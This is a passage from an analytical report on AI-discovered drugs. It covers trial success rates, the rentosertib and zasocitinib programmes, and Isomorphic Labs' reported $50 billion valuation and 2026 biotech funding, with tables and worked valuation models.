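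Sources differ on how many drugs pass each phase. The FDA tells patients that about 70 per cent of drugs pass Phase 1, 33 per cent pass Phase 2 and 25 to 30 per cent pass Phase 3, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. At those rates, only 6 or 7 per cent of drugs would pass all three phases, about half the share that Wong, Siah and Lo found. Much of the gap is probably because researchers cover different years and use different methods to count a drug that companies test in several diseases. Whether AI drugs beat the average therefore depends partly on which average one picks.

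Drugs most often fail because they do not help patients enough. Hwang and colleagues looked at 640 new treatments in Phase 3 trials and found that 54 per cent failed, with nearly 57 per cent of those failures due to inadequate benefit.

### Counts of AI-discovered drugs

The best-known figures come from *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, which Jayatunga and colleagues published in 2024. They searched the pipelines of more than 100 biotech companies built around AI and found 75 drugs that had entered trials since 2015. *The Omics-Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost-Effective Precision Medicine* reports that 21 of 24 had passed Phase 1 and four of ten had passed Phase 2.

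A May 2026 count by the IQVIA Institute, part of a company that runs trials for drug makers, supports the same conclusion. It compared AI-enabled programmes at small biotech companies with other programmes at companies of the same kind and size. Over the latest three years, 75 per cent of the AI-enabled programmes passed Phase 1, which *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) calls a substantial advantage. In Phase 2, the AI-enabled programmes did about as well as the others. Too few had finished Phase 3 to analyse.

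BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* cites PitchBook figures that also show high Phase 1 success for AI companies, and PitchBook's industry averages, which are in the table below. The figures for AI companies are so close to the 2024 count that PitchBook probably reused that count, so they add little new evidence.

| Group | Passed Phase 1 | Passed Phase 2 |
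|---|---|---|
| All drugs, FDA | About 70% | About 33% |
| All drugs, PitchBook | 40–65% | 29% |
| AI-discovered drugs, 2024 count | 88% (21 of 24) | 40% (4 of 10) |
| AI-enabled programmes at small companies, IQVIA 2026 | 75% | Level with similar companies |

The Phase 2 sample is too small to support a firm conclusion. With four successes in ten, the true rate could plausibly be from about 17 to 69 per cent. If AI made no difference and the true rate were PitchBook's 29 per cent, at least four of ten drugs would succeed about a third of the time. The Phase 1 result is harder to attribute to chance. At an ordinary success rate of 65 per cent, at least 21 of 24 drugs would pass only about once in 75 tries.

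Whether a drug "passes" Phase 1 also depends partly on whether its owner chooses to continue. A large drug company with dozens of projects often drops a safe drug for commercial reasons, whereas a young AI company with two or three drugs, and investors waiting for news, has a strong incentive to continue. IQVIA reduced this problem by comparing companies of similar size. The 2024 count did not, and an October 2026 review, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, warns that the count's sample was not random.

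Both counts also cover much more than molecules designed by AI. Jayatunga and colleagues included vaccines, old drugs for which AI had suggested new uses, and drugs aimed at targets that AI had picked. IQVIA checked that AI had been involved, but it included some programmes in which AI only helped choose the disease or the patients. According to Roland, the largest group in IQVIA's count used AI to design a molecule, typically against a known target. Much of Isomorphic's work appears to be of that kind, so IQVIA's count is more relevant. However, Roland does not give separate results for that group.

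Even if the figures are taken at face value, the improvement is moderate. If 100 ordinary drugs entered trials, 50 might pass Phase 1 and 20 might then pass Phase 2. At the 2024 count's rates, 88 would pass Phase 1 and 35 Phase 2. Boston Consulting Group, which carried out the 2024 analysis, assumed ordinary success in Phase 3 and called the net effect positive but modest, as ProMarket noted. Dubach put the resulting share of drugs reaching approval at 9–18 per cent, up from 5–10 per cent.

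The gain also comes at the cheapest stage, and nobody yet knows whether AI prevents any of the far costlier failures in Phase 3.

### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is the most complete test so far of using AI to find both a drug's target and the molecule that acts on it. Insilico Medicine, an AI drug company listed in Hong Kong, developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills patients within two to four years of diagnosis. Existing drugs slow the scarring but do not reverse it. Insilico's software ranked possible targets using data from diseased tissue, scientific papers and patents, and picked TNIK, a protein that few researchers had connected with the disease. A second program generated molecules to block it.

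*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* describes a Phase 1 trial in 78 healthy people. Insilico then ran a Phase 2a trial at 22 hospitals and clinics in China. The 71 patients took either rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. The trial mainly tested safety, but researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath, which falls as the lungs scar.

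AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) reported these serious adverse events, meaning harmful medical events during treatment that may or may not be due to the drug:

| Treatment | Patients | Patients with a serious adverse event |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 17 | 3 |
| 30 mg once a day | 18 | 2 |
| 30 mg twice a day | 18 | 4 |
| 60 mg once a day | 18 | 7 |

Lung capacity rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the group taking 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 ml in the placebo group. A gain of any size is unusual in this disease. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of values reasonably consistent with the data, was 10.9 to 185.9 ml for the drug and −116.1 to 75.6 ml for the placebo. Combining the two gives a difference of about 119 ml, with a range from roughly 10 ml worse than placebo to 250 ml better. The result is encouraging but does not rule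 out the possibility that the drug has no effect.

The group with the best lung results also had the most serious adverse events, seven among 18 patients compared with three among 17 on placebo. In groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance. Still, liver damage and diarrhoea were the most common side effects that made patients stop treatment, so researchers will have to monitor patients' livers closely in the Phase 3 trial.

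Insilico skipped the larger Phase 2b trial that would normally come next and went straight to Phase 3 in China, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*. The company dosed the first patient in September 2026. Insilico Medicine (2026) plans to enrol 320 patients, who will take rentosertib or a placebo once a day for 52 weeks. If the two groups are equal in size and patients vary as much as they did in Phase 2a, the new trial should measure the difference between the groups to within about 40 ml, compared with 130 ml in the earlier one. Lung capacity may vary more over a full year, so the margin could be wider.

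Proffitt (2026) reported in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* that Insilico expects first results by December 2029 and, if they are good, approval in September 2030. Skipping Phase 2b saves time but raises the risk, because the company is committing to a large, year-long trial based on results from 18 patients who took the 60 mg dose for 12 weeks.

### Zasocitinib

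No regulator had approved an AI-designed drug by early December 2026. IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026) found none in October, and AIAIAI.FYI found none when it last checked on 18 November. The drug closest to approval, if it counts as AI-designed, is zasocitinib, a daily pill for psoriasis. The FDA is due to decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). The European regulator is also reviewing it.

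Zasocitinib blocks TYK2, a protein that passes on inflammatory signals in immune cells. The Japanese drug company Takeda bought it from Nimbus Therapeutics in a deal worth up to $6 billion, $4 billion of it upfront. Takeda then ran two Phase 3 trials in adults with moderate to severe plaque psoriasis, one with 693 people and the other with 1,108. Both trials compared zasocitinib with a placebo and with apremilast, an older pill. PharmaShots' *Takeda Presents P-III (LATITUDE) Studies Data on Zasocitinib in Plaque Psoriasis* (2026) and Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026) report the results after 16 weeks.

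| Result | Zasocitinib | Placebo | Apremilast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear or almost clear skin, smaller trial | 71.4% | 10.7% | 32.1% |
| Clear or almost clear skin, larger trial | 69.2% | 12.6% | 29.7% |
| Completely clear skin, smaller trial | 33.4% | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| Completely clear skin, larger trial | 25.2% | 1.1% | 4.3% |

AJMC (2026) reported that serious adverse events affected 3 per cent of patients on zasocitinib, compared with 1.5 per cent on apremilast and less than 1 per cent on placebo.

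Takeda also tested zasocitinib against deucravacitinib, a Bristol Myers Squibb pill that blocks the same protein, TYK2, in 606 adults. After 16 weeks, 36.5 per cent of those on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, against 13.9 per cent on deucravacitinib, according to Campbell (2026), in *EADV 2026*. This is the most useful result for judging Isomorphic because the two drugs share a target, so the difference must come from the molecules and the doses patients can take.

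How much of this is due to AI is disputed. Extrapolations' *Selective TYK2 Inhibition*, published by the software company Schrödinger, describes how its scientists and Nimbus Therapeutics' chemists designed the drug. They used FEP+, the physics-based program against which Isomorphic later compared IsoDDE, to assess more than 13,000 compounds by computer. They estimated that the same work would have taken more than five years in the laboratory. In 2022, Nimbus called the approach structure-based drug design and stressed computational chemistry and crystal structures. AIAIAI.FYI's account also mentions some machine learning, but quotes Nimbus's research chief, Peter Tummino, as saying that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use".

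Tummino's caution is fair. Genetic studies had already linked TYK2 to immune disease, so the team did not need AI to find the target. The team also learned from a Bristol Myers Squibb paper that a different site on the protein would allow a more selective drug, and abandoned a nearly finished candidate to target that site. Zasocitinib is strong evidence that accurate binding calculations can help chemists make a better drug, but weak evidence for the machine-learning models that most AI drug companies, including Isomorphic, rely on.

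One of those companies, Generate Biomedicines, already has an antibody in Phase 3. It is testing GB-0895, which it says it "optimized using AI", in two severe asthma trials of 786 people each. Results should come in late 2028 or early 2029. The antibody targets TSLP, the same protein as an approved asthma drug, so these trials too will mainly test whether AI can improve a molecule.

### Drugs that companies have dropped

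DSP-1181, a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder, was one of the first AI-designed molecules to enter trials. Exscientia, a British AI company, and the Japanese drug maker Sumitomo announced in 2020 that they had found it in less than 12 months. Sumitomo dropped it after Phase 1, which usually tests safety, although its safety results were favourable. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* says that such decisions are often based on efficacy, competition or business strategy rather than a fault in the molecule.

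Schrödinger halted work on its leukaemia drug SGR-2921 in August 2025 after two deaths that doctors linked to the treatment, IntuitionLabs reported. The company had designed the drug with the same kind of physics-based software that helped produce zasocitinib. People with advanced leukaemia are very ill and their drugs are often toxic, so one such failure does not discredit the method. But it shows that a drug can have unexpected effects in patients even when a company has predicted its binding well.

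REC-994, from the American company Recursion, got further. Recursion uses machine learning to compare images of diseased and treated cells. It tested REC-994 in 62 people with cerebral cavernous malformation, in which abnormal clusters of blood vessels form in the brain. After a year, the clusters appeared to be shrinking on scans of patients on the higher dose, but the patients did not report feeling better. Recursion stopped development in May 2025 because longer follow-up had not confirmed the early signs. The molecule was already known, and AI had suggested a new use for it rather than designing it.

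Like REC-994 at the same stage, Insilico's rentosertib has shown a promising measurement in a small trial but little clear evidence that patients felt better. Researchers called the trial's quality-of-life results "largely inconclusive", although cough improved in the 60 mg group. Rentosertib may well do better than REC-994, but the similarity is a good reason to wait for Phase 3 results.

### Faster design

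The evidence that AI speeds up drug design is fairly good, although most of it comes from companies that promote the technology. Insilico Medicine says it takes 12 to 18 months on average to choose a candidate drug, compared with 2.5 to 4 years by traditional methods. It also says its chemists make only 60 to 200 molecules per programme. A July 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, uses a longer benchmark of 4 to 5 years for the same early work, which makes the saving look larger.

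AI saved a smaller share of the time for the whole project, because once a company has its candidate, "you're moving with the speed of traffic", Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told Proffitt. Insilico identified TNIK at the end of 2019 and hopes for approval almost 11 years later. By Insilico's own comparison, traditional methods would have taken one to two and a half years longer, so AI would have shortened the total by roughly a tenth to a fifth.

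Zasocitinib was slow to develop. Nimbus chose TYK2 as a target in 2011 and identified the compound in 2020, and the FDA's decision is not due until 2027. Across the industry, development times lengthened in 2025 to match the longest of the past decade, according to Roland, mainly because trials took longer and companies left longer gaps between them.

This claim should apply to Isomorphic more easily than the others, because its models can score molecules quickly for any disease. However, the company has not yet shown this in practice.

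### Safer molecules

The high Phase 1 pass rates support the idea that AI helps chemists make molecules that the body absorbs properly and tolerates at useful doses, which is how *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* interprets them. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* attributes a less flattering explanation to Bender and colleagues, that most AI companies have worked on familiar biology with low-risk chemistry, and their drugs would probably have done well in Phase 1 anyway. The published counts can't distinguish between these explanations, because nobody has compared AI-designed drugs with ordinary ones against the same targets.

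Passing Phase 1 is also limited evidence of safety. A side effect that occurs in one person in 100 has a 60 per cent chance of not appearing in a trial of 50 people. Such harms usually emerge in Phase 3 or after approval, stages at which AI-designed drugs have almost no record.

Other companies' pass rates are only limited evidence that Isomorphic's drugs will do well in trials. Those companies may have done well because they chose easy targets, an advantage that will not carry over to the difficult targets Novartis picked for Isomorphic. If their software did produce better molecules, Isomorphic's should be able to do the same.

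### Drugs that work more often

The claim that matters most to investors has little support so far. Neither count found a clear advantage for AI-discovered drugs in Phase 2, and *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* concludes that they have progressed through trials at much the same rate as others. The usual explanation is that Phase 2 mainly tests the choice of target rather than the molecule.

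The comparison between zasocitinib and deucravacitinib shows that this explanation is too simple. Both drugs target TYK2, but zasocitinib cleared patients' skin more than two and a half times as often. Nimbus and Schrödinger designed that one molecule over many years, and Isomorphic's best case is that it can achieve similar results repeatedly and faster. IsoDDE's published affinity scores match or beat those of FEP+, which makes that plausible. But TYK2 was already a proven target. With an unproven target, a better molecule may only show more convincingly that acting on the target doesn't treat the disease.

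Isomorphic's own trials will take a long time to show whether its drugs succeed more often than others. Suppose the ordinary Phase 2 success rate is 30 per cent and the company's true rate is 50 per cent, a remarkable improvement. Even if all 20 of its programmes completed Phase 2, it would have only about a 59 per cent chance of ten or more successes, the number needed to make luck an unlikely explanation. Investors will have to value the company several more times before they have that many results.

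## The reported $50 billion valuation

Isomorphic has never published a valuation. The figure of about $50 billion comes from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg before the round closed, and nobody has confirmed a final price.

### Where the figure comes from

Bloomberg first reported the talks on 8 October 2026, saying they were at an early stage and could value the company at $40 billion or more, perhaps as much as $50 billion. Isomorphic did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment, according to 董's Chinese summary of the story, *估值至少达400亿美元！Alphabet旗下AI 药物研发公司Isomorphic Labs正就融资进行谈判*. Other outlets used different ends of the range in their headlines, including *Alphabet’s biolab in funding talks at $40B valuation* (Gonzalez, 2026) and *Alphabet spinoff Isomorphic Labs reportedly raising funding at up to $50B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026).

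On 4 November, Bloomberg reported that Isomorphic was in talks to raise about $5 billion at a valuation of about $50 billion. According to Dina, Bloomberg's sources said the financing had not closed and the details could change. When Isomorphic announced the round on 17 November, it declined to give Reuters a valuation, according to MoveTheNeedle.news.

The reported $50 billion valuation is probably close. Bloomberg's sources were right that the round would raise $5 billion, and people who knew that two weeks early probably had a good idea of the valuation too. But they may have known only the valuation the company was asking for, and people who describe an unfinished deal to reporters sometimes stand to gain from a high number.

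Others repeated the figure with increasing certainty. On 19 November, *50亿美元！AI制药最大单笔融资诞生* (王, 2026) described it as a media report and added that the company had disclosed nothing. A day later, *诺奖得主，融了330亿* (虎嗅网, 2026), an article on a Chinese business site, stated as fact that the valuation had passed $50 billion.

### The increase since the earlier rounds

Nobody can calculate the increase reliably because the earlier valuations are also undisclosed. The company did not disclose its valuation in March 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s AI Drug Unit Raises $600 Million From OpenAI Backer* (2025). In May 2026, Hassabis declined to give either the valuation or the size of Alphabet's stake, 董 reported.

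Only outside estimates are available for the valuation in the May round. The Private Ledger's investment newsletter, *The Breakdown*, cited figures ranging from $10–12 billion to $15–20 billion. These may have been calculated mostly from the size of the round. Investors often buy 10 to 20 per cent of a company in one round, and $2.1 billion would buy that much at a valuation of between $10.5 billion and $21 billion.

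The fair way to measure the price increase is to compare May's post-money valuation with November's pre-money valuation, which would be $45 billion if the reported $50 billion included the new cash. If the estimates are roughly right, a share bought in May would then have been worth 2.25 to 4.5 times as much by November. The company started no human trials in those six months. New laboratory results may explain some of the increase, but only the investors have seen them.

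### What $5 billion bought

Bloomberg's reports, as other outlets relayed them, leave open whether the $50 billion includes the new money, though the answer makes little difference to the new investors' share.

| Meaning of "$50 billion" | Value before the round | Value after the round | Share bought for $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-money | $45 billion | $50 billion | 10% |
| Pre-money | $50 billion | $55 billion | 9.1% |

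The word "about" adds as much uncertainty. If the true post-money figure were $46 billion, the investors would have bought 10.9 per cent.

In either case, $50 billion may be more than all the shares would sell for, because it applies the price of the newest shares to every share. The holders of the newest shares may have the right to be paid first if the company is sold. Isomorphic has not said whether they have this right, so the following example is hypothetical.

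Suppose investors pay $5 billion for 10 per cent of a company, with that right attached, and the company is equally likely to be sold later for $50 billion or $5 billion. If it sells for $50 billion, the new investors receive 10 per cent, or $5 billion. If it sells for $5 billion, they receive all of it and everyone else gets nothing. They recover their money either way, so $5 billion is a reasonable price for their shares if one ignores the wait. The headline valuation is $50 billion, but the company is worth $27.5 billion on average.

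Most real cases are less extreme, and investors usually give up this right if the company lists on a stock exchange. The Private Ledger expects Isomorphic to stay private for some time, because its backers can fund it without a listing. That also means ordinary stock-market investors could go years without testing the price.

The round sold about a tenth of the company to the investors who wanted it most, including Alphabet. Anyone trying to sell the other nine tenths at once would have to persuade buyers who had more doubts, and would probably get less per share unless a large drug company was willing to pay extra for control of Isomorphic.

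### How many drugs $50 billion requires

Since investors are paying mainly for future drugs, a simple model can give a rough idea of how many they need. The value today of one programme is:

Value today = V × p ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

Here V is the drug's value on the day of approval, p is the chance of reaching approval, t is the number of years until then, and r is the yearly return investors want. The last part of the formula reduces the value of money that arrives later. All the inputs are assumptions.

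| Assumption | Amount | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| Value at approval (V) | $5 billion | Generous: equal to about $0.8 billion of profit a year for ten years |
| Chance of approval (p) | 10% | Slightly below the 12% Isomorphic has cited for drugs entering trials, as some programmes stop earlier |
| Time to approval (t) | 10 years | From early design to the regulator's decision |
| Yearly return (r) | 10% | The risk of failure is already in p |
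| Development costs | None | Added below |
| Isomorphic's share of the drug | 100% | Too high for programmes with partners |

A drug programme with a 10 per cent chance of being worth $5 billion in ten years is worth about $0.19 billion today, at a discount rate of 10 per cent a year. Twenty such programmes, roughly the number Isomorphic has, would be worth about $3.9 billion, and it would take about 260 to reach $50 billion.

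The next table changes the odds and the time and leaves everything else as it was.

| Change | One programme today | Twenty programmes | Programmes needed for $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.19 billion | $3.9 billion | 260 |
| 5% chance of approval | $0.10 billion | $1.9 billion | 520 |
| 20% chance | $0.39 billion | $7.7 billion | 130 |
| 50% chance | $0.96 billion | $19.3 billion | 52 |
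| Approval in 15 years | $0.12 billion | $2.4 billion | 420 |
| Approval in 7 years | $0.26 billion | $5.1 billion | 195 |
| Approval in 5 years | $0.31 billion | $6.2 billion | 160 |
| 20% chance and 7 years | $0.51 billion | $10.3 billion | 97 |

Raising the chance of approval matters more than saving time. Doubling that chance doubles the value, whereas saving three years adds only a third. Speed alone could double the value only if drugs went from first design to approval in less than three years, and human trials usually take longer than that by themselves. This is awkward for Isomorphic, because results from other companies are fairly good evidence that AI speeds up design but weak evidence that it makes drugs more likely to work.

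A drug's value matters as much as its odds of success, and a few drugs are worth far more than $5 billion. A programme with a 10 per cent chance of producing a $100 billion drug would be worth as much today as all 20 programmes in the basic model. Investors may well be hoping for one or two such drugs, but they can't know which programme will produce them, and Isomorphic hasn't disclosed its targets.

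If each approved drug is worth $5 billion, the 20 existing programmes cannot justify the $50 billion valuation. Even if all of them were certain to win approval in ten years, they would be worth $38.6 billion today. The new cash doesn't close the gap, because the company will spend it on development, and the model does not yet include development costs.

Adding the costs makes the result considerably worse. The amounts assumed earlier were $30 million for safety studies and Phase 1, $50 million for Phase 2 and $300 million for Phase 3. If half the programmes reach Phase 2 and a sixth reach Phase 3, the average cost is $105 million per programme, or about $70 million discounted to today if the money is spent in years two, four and six. Each programme is then worth about $0.12 billion, and a $50 billion valuation requires about 410 of them.

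Isomorphic will also receive only part of the value of drugs it designs for partners. If half of the 20 programmes belong to partners, and Isomorphic's milestones and royalties come to 15 per cent of each of those drugs' value, the 20 would be worth about $2.2 billion before costs instead of $3.9 billion.

Fortune (2025) reported that Isomorphic planned to license out its own drugs after early trials. If it does, the total need not fall in the same way, because a buyer should pay for each drug's remaining chance of success. The Private Ledger argued that Isomorphic could sell part of its rights in each drug and keep the rest, because Alphabet's backing means it does not need a large payment immediately.

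### Comparison with listed companies

The market values below are approximate and come from different dates. Share prices may have moved a good deal since June.

| Company | Approximate value | Date | Most advanced work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursion | $1.9 billion | November 2026 | Drugs in human trials |
| Insilico Medicine | Probably $2.8 billion | June 2026 | Rentosertib, in Phase 3 since September |
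| Isomorphic | About $50 billion, reported | November 2026 | Preclinical |
| Novartis | $250 billion | June 2026 | Many approved drugs |
| Eli Lilly | More than $1 trillion | June 2026 | Many approved drugs |

The Recursion figure comes from 虎嗅网's *AI制药史上最大融资来了* (2026), which put Isomorphic's reported valuation at more than 25 times Recursion's. The other market values are from the newsletter The Private Ledger. It gave Insilico's as "$22 billion", but Insilico's shares trade in Hong Kong dollars, and HK$22 billion is about US$2.8 billion. If the figure is in US dollars, Isomorphic would be worth a little over twice as much as Insilico, rather than about 18 times as much.

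Recursion is the least favorable comparison for Isomorphic's valuation. In 2024 it bought Exscientia, the British company behind one of the first AI-designed drugs to enter trials. Investors once saw both companies as leaders of the field, and both suffered setbacks, as 虎嗅网 noted. Recursion's $1.9 billion value therefore covers the software, data and remaining drugs of two companies that made much the same promise as Isomorphic.

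Isomorphic's supporters can reasonably answer that its models are better. Recursion's best-known work relied on images of cells, and its affinity model, Nesso-1, appeared only in 2026. But part of the gap in valuation may exist because Recursion has published disappointing trial results, while Isomorphic has had no trials. Isomorphic's investors can still hope that its first drugs will work, as Recursion's investors could before its results came in.

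Partner payments don't explain the gap with Insilico either. According to 虎嗅网, Lilly agreed to pay Insilico $115 million upfront in a deal worth up to about $2.75 billion. Lilly and Novartis together paid Isomorphic $82.5 million at signing. The deals may cover different kinds of work, so the comparison is weak evidence about whose technology is better, but it suggests that drug companies are not paying Isomorphic a premium.

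For investors to earn an average return of 15 per cent a year over ten years, Isomorphic's value would have to rise from $50 billion to about $202 billion, roughly four fifths of what Novartis was worth in June. If the company sold enough new shares in the meantime to reduce existing investors' percentage stakes by a fifth, it would have to be worth about $253 billion, slightly more than Novartis.

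These are averages that include the chance of failure. If investors think there is an even chance that Isomorphic will end up worthless, success would have to make it worth about $405 billion, even if it sold no more shares. Lilly is worth more than twice that, but it has been selling medicines since the nineteenth century.

### The case for paying for a platform

The main argument for the price is that investors are buying a method of designing drugs that Isomorphic can reuse. In the company's release, Jaderberg spoke of "repeatable scientific advancements" every week (Isomorphic Labs). A biotech company with one drug may have almost nothing left if that drug fails. After a failed drug, Isomorphic would still have its models, staff and records of which molecules failed and why, and it could use those records to improve the next design.

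This means the company no longer needs hundreds of programmes at once. A yearly amount that continues indefinitely is worth that amount divided by the rate of return. If Isomorphic started one programme a year, each worth $0.193 billion, the series would be worth $1.93 billion today. It could justify a $50 billion valuation by starting 26 a year, or about 41 a year after subtracting trial costs.

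Starting 26 programmes a year would be demanding but not absurd. At a 10 per cent success rate, that would eventually lead to two or three approvals a year, about a twentieth of the FDA's annual total and roughly what the most productive large drug companies achieve. Isomorphic has started just over 20 programmes in its first five years, or about four a year, so it would have to start them six to ten times as fast and sustain that pace.

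Someone who believes Hassabis's talk of "hundreds of drugs a year" would find $50 billion cheap. On the same assumptions, 100 new programmes a year would be worth $193 billion before costs. Even an investor who sees only a one-in-four chance that the engine works as promised would find the price fair if the company would be worth $170 billion today with a successful engine and $10 billion with an ordinary one. Reaching $170 billion would take about 88 programmes a year, or 44 if better design also doubled the success rate.

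The British fund, Sovereign AI, made a different point in Isomorphic's favour, saying the company was designing "medicines that would otherwise never be made". The first effective drug against a target on which everyone else has failed would have few competitors and could be worth much more than $5 billion. The difficult targets Novartis chose would fit this argument, although they would also lower the odds of success.

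A platform can also earn money from other companies' projects. The newsletter The Private Ledger quoted a commentator who called Isomorphic "the engine everyone else wants to rent". Such income can explain only a small part of the valuation today. The newsletter cited a market-research estimate of $2.35 billion for the whole AI drug discovery market, rising to $13.77 billion in 2033. The reported valuation is about 21 times the first figure and more than three times the second.

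Its larger estimate is more favourable to Isomorphic. Drug companies worldwide spent about $306 billion on research and development in 2024, roughly a third of it before human trials. If Isomorphic earned 5 per cent of that third, its revenue would be about $5 billion a year, and investors might value a fast-growing software business at ten times its revenue. But Lilly and Novartis paid Isomorphic only a little over $80 million in 2024, so its revenue would have to grow about sixtyfold.

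All of this requires the engine to stay ahead. The Private Ledger saw a lasting advantage in Isomorphic's right to use AlphaFold 3 commercially while others could not. That advantage has largely gone, because other teams have built open models of the same kind, and one of them came close to IsoDDE's antibody results within five months. Isomorphic's remaining exclusive assets might be its private data and the unpublished part of the engine's design. If rivals can match those too, they will compete for the same targets, and each drug will be worth less.

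Designing more molecules would also require the capacity to make and test them. In May, Hassabis told Fortune (2026) that he had "no doubt" the company would build automated laboratories at some point. He said the automation needed more research first, so part of the platform that investors are paying for is still only planned.

### The case for waiting for trials

Sceptics argue that a drug has little value until it works in people, and that a method for designing drugs is worth no more than the drugs it produces. 王 acknowledged that the chance to avoid expensive dead ends attracted investors, but concluded that the company's first trials would determine whether savings in the laboratory become a real return. An unnamed biotech executive told The Private Ledger that in biotech "things either work or they don't", and that many researchers feared biology was being "treated as a pure data analysis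 problem".

Drug companies already price molecules this way. Takeda paid $4 billion upfront for zasocitinib, a drug that had done well in Phase 2. At that price, $50 billion would have bought 12 such drugs. Many investors seem to share the preference for human data. A few days after the Series C, Eluri (2026) reported in *Milestone Monday* that they were no longer willing to fund anything with an AI label and were moving money to companies with drugs in trials.

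The sceptics are right that the current programmes are worth a small fraction of $50 billion on any ordinary assumptions. But a platform can have value before its first trial. A tool that reliably saved chemists two years and thousands of failed molecules would be worth something even if its drugs succeeded only as often as other companies' drugs. Judging by the model, such a tool would be worth $50 billion only if Isomorphic also started far more programmes than it does now.

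The most important disagreement is therefore whether the engine raises the success rate, and starting a first trial will do little to settle it. One commentator told The Private Ledger that the whole field would be revalued when someone first took an AI-designed molecule, but such drugs have been in trials since 2020. The direct effect of a first trial on Isomorphic's value should be small. In the basic model, entering Phase 1 raises a drug's value by less than $0.1 billion, to $0.28 billion, assuming a 12 per cent chance of approval in eight years.

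A good Phase 2 result would change the value much more. If it raised the chance of approval to 50 per cent, with four years left, the same drug would be worth about $1.7 billion. The result would also give investors their first direct reason to raise the odds they assign to Isomorphic's other programmes, although one success could easily be luck.

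## Biotech funding and the AI market in November 2026

Isomorphic raised its $5 billion from both biotech and AI investors. Biotech investors were spending more than they had in several years, mostly on a few companies, but AI investors had just lost a great deal of money on Nvidia shares.

### The largest private biotech rounds

The $5 billion Series C is the largest funding round any private biotech company has announced. It is two thirds larger than the previous record, the $3 billion that Altos Labs launched with in January 2022. Altos is an American company that hopes to reverse disease by rejuvenating cells.

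Two databases support the claim. In May, BioCentury's *Isomorphic aims to scale new predictive AI model with $2.1B* (2026) ranked Isomorphic's round that month second among all biotech venture rounds in the BCIQ database, behind only Altos. MedCity News' *This TechBio Startup Just Raised $2B Without Disclosing a Single Detail* (2026) reported the same order from PitchBook's data. Neither ranking covers the months after May, but *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise* (Jensen, 2026) reported that Isomorphic's two rounds were the largest in biotech in 2026, so no other company can have raised a larger round in between.

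| Rank | Round | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Isomorphic Labs, Series C | November 2026 | $5 billion |
| 2 | Altos Labs, launch funding | January 2022 | $3 billion |
| 3 | Isomorphic Labs, Series B | May 2026 | $2.1 billion |

Even Isomorphic's $600 million round in March 2025 was the largest biopharma venture raise in the first half of that year, according to BioSpace's *The Top Five Biopharma Venture Capital Raises of H1, 2025* (2025).

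Altos is not an encouraging precedent. Ben Zercher, the PitchBook analyst who followed both companies, told MedCity News in May that Altos had given no details of a molecule or clinical programme more than four years after its launch. He said both companies had been far less open than is normal for a biotech raising so much, though Altos had at least cited published research to support its approach.

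In June 2026 Parabilis Medicines, which is developing a cancer drug, raised $670 million in the biotech industry's largest-ever initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. BioSpace's *5 largest VC rounds of H1 2026* (2026) reported both the IPO and Isomorphic's May round. In November Isomorphic raised more than seven times as much as Parabilis without going public.

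A $5 billion round is much less remarkable among AI companies. *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI was trying to raise $20 billion from private investors in early December. This helps explain why Isomorphic went to technology investors, who are used to investing sums that biotech funds rarely do.

### Where the money went in 2026

HedgeCo's *Isomorphic Labs Raised $5 Billion in a Series C* (2026) reported that drug-discovery start-ups had raised a record $23.2 billion in 2026, a figure it credited to Quartz. It did not explain who had compiled the figure, which companies were covered or whether the Series C was included. Isomorphic's two rounds made up 31 per cent of the total if the Series C was included, or 25 per cent of a larger total of $28.2 billion if it was not.

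The $23.2 billion can't be a record for biopharma as a whole. Biopharma companies raised about $8 billion to $9 billion in each of the five quarters to mid-2025, or roughly $34 billion a year, according to PitchBook figures cited by BioSpace. The $23.2 billion must cover a narrower group of companies or use a stricter definition. The Series C alone was worth more than half of what the whole industry raised in a typical quarter on PitchBook's figures.

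BioPharma Dive's count is smaller but more clearly defined, covering biotech companies backed by 26 investment firms. Wu (2026) reported in *Biotech startup funding gap widens despite rebound in VC investment* that at least 68 of these companies together raised more than $9.1 billion in the first half of 2026, the highest first-half total since 2022. About 76 per cent of the money came in rounds of $100 million or more.

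Isomorphic accounts for only part of this concentration. If the $9.1 billion includes its May round, excluding that round lowers the share of large rounds to about 69 per cent.

Most of the companies in Wu's count already had drugs in testing. Mike Nelson, a partner at the law firm Cooley, told BioSpace that later-stage rounds totaled $4.5 billion in the first quarter, the most for that quarter in recent years. Early-stage rounds were on course for their lowest annual number since before the pandemic. Isomorphic is an exception because it raised $5 billion with no drug in trials.

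Isomorphic raised $2.1 billion, the most of any company on BioSpace's list of the half-year's five largest rounds. The next four, NewLimit ($435 million), Beeline Medicines ($426 million), Parabilis ($305 million) and Corxel ($287 million), raised about $1.45 billion combined.

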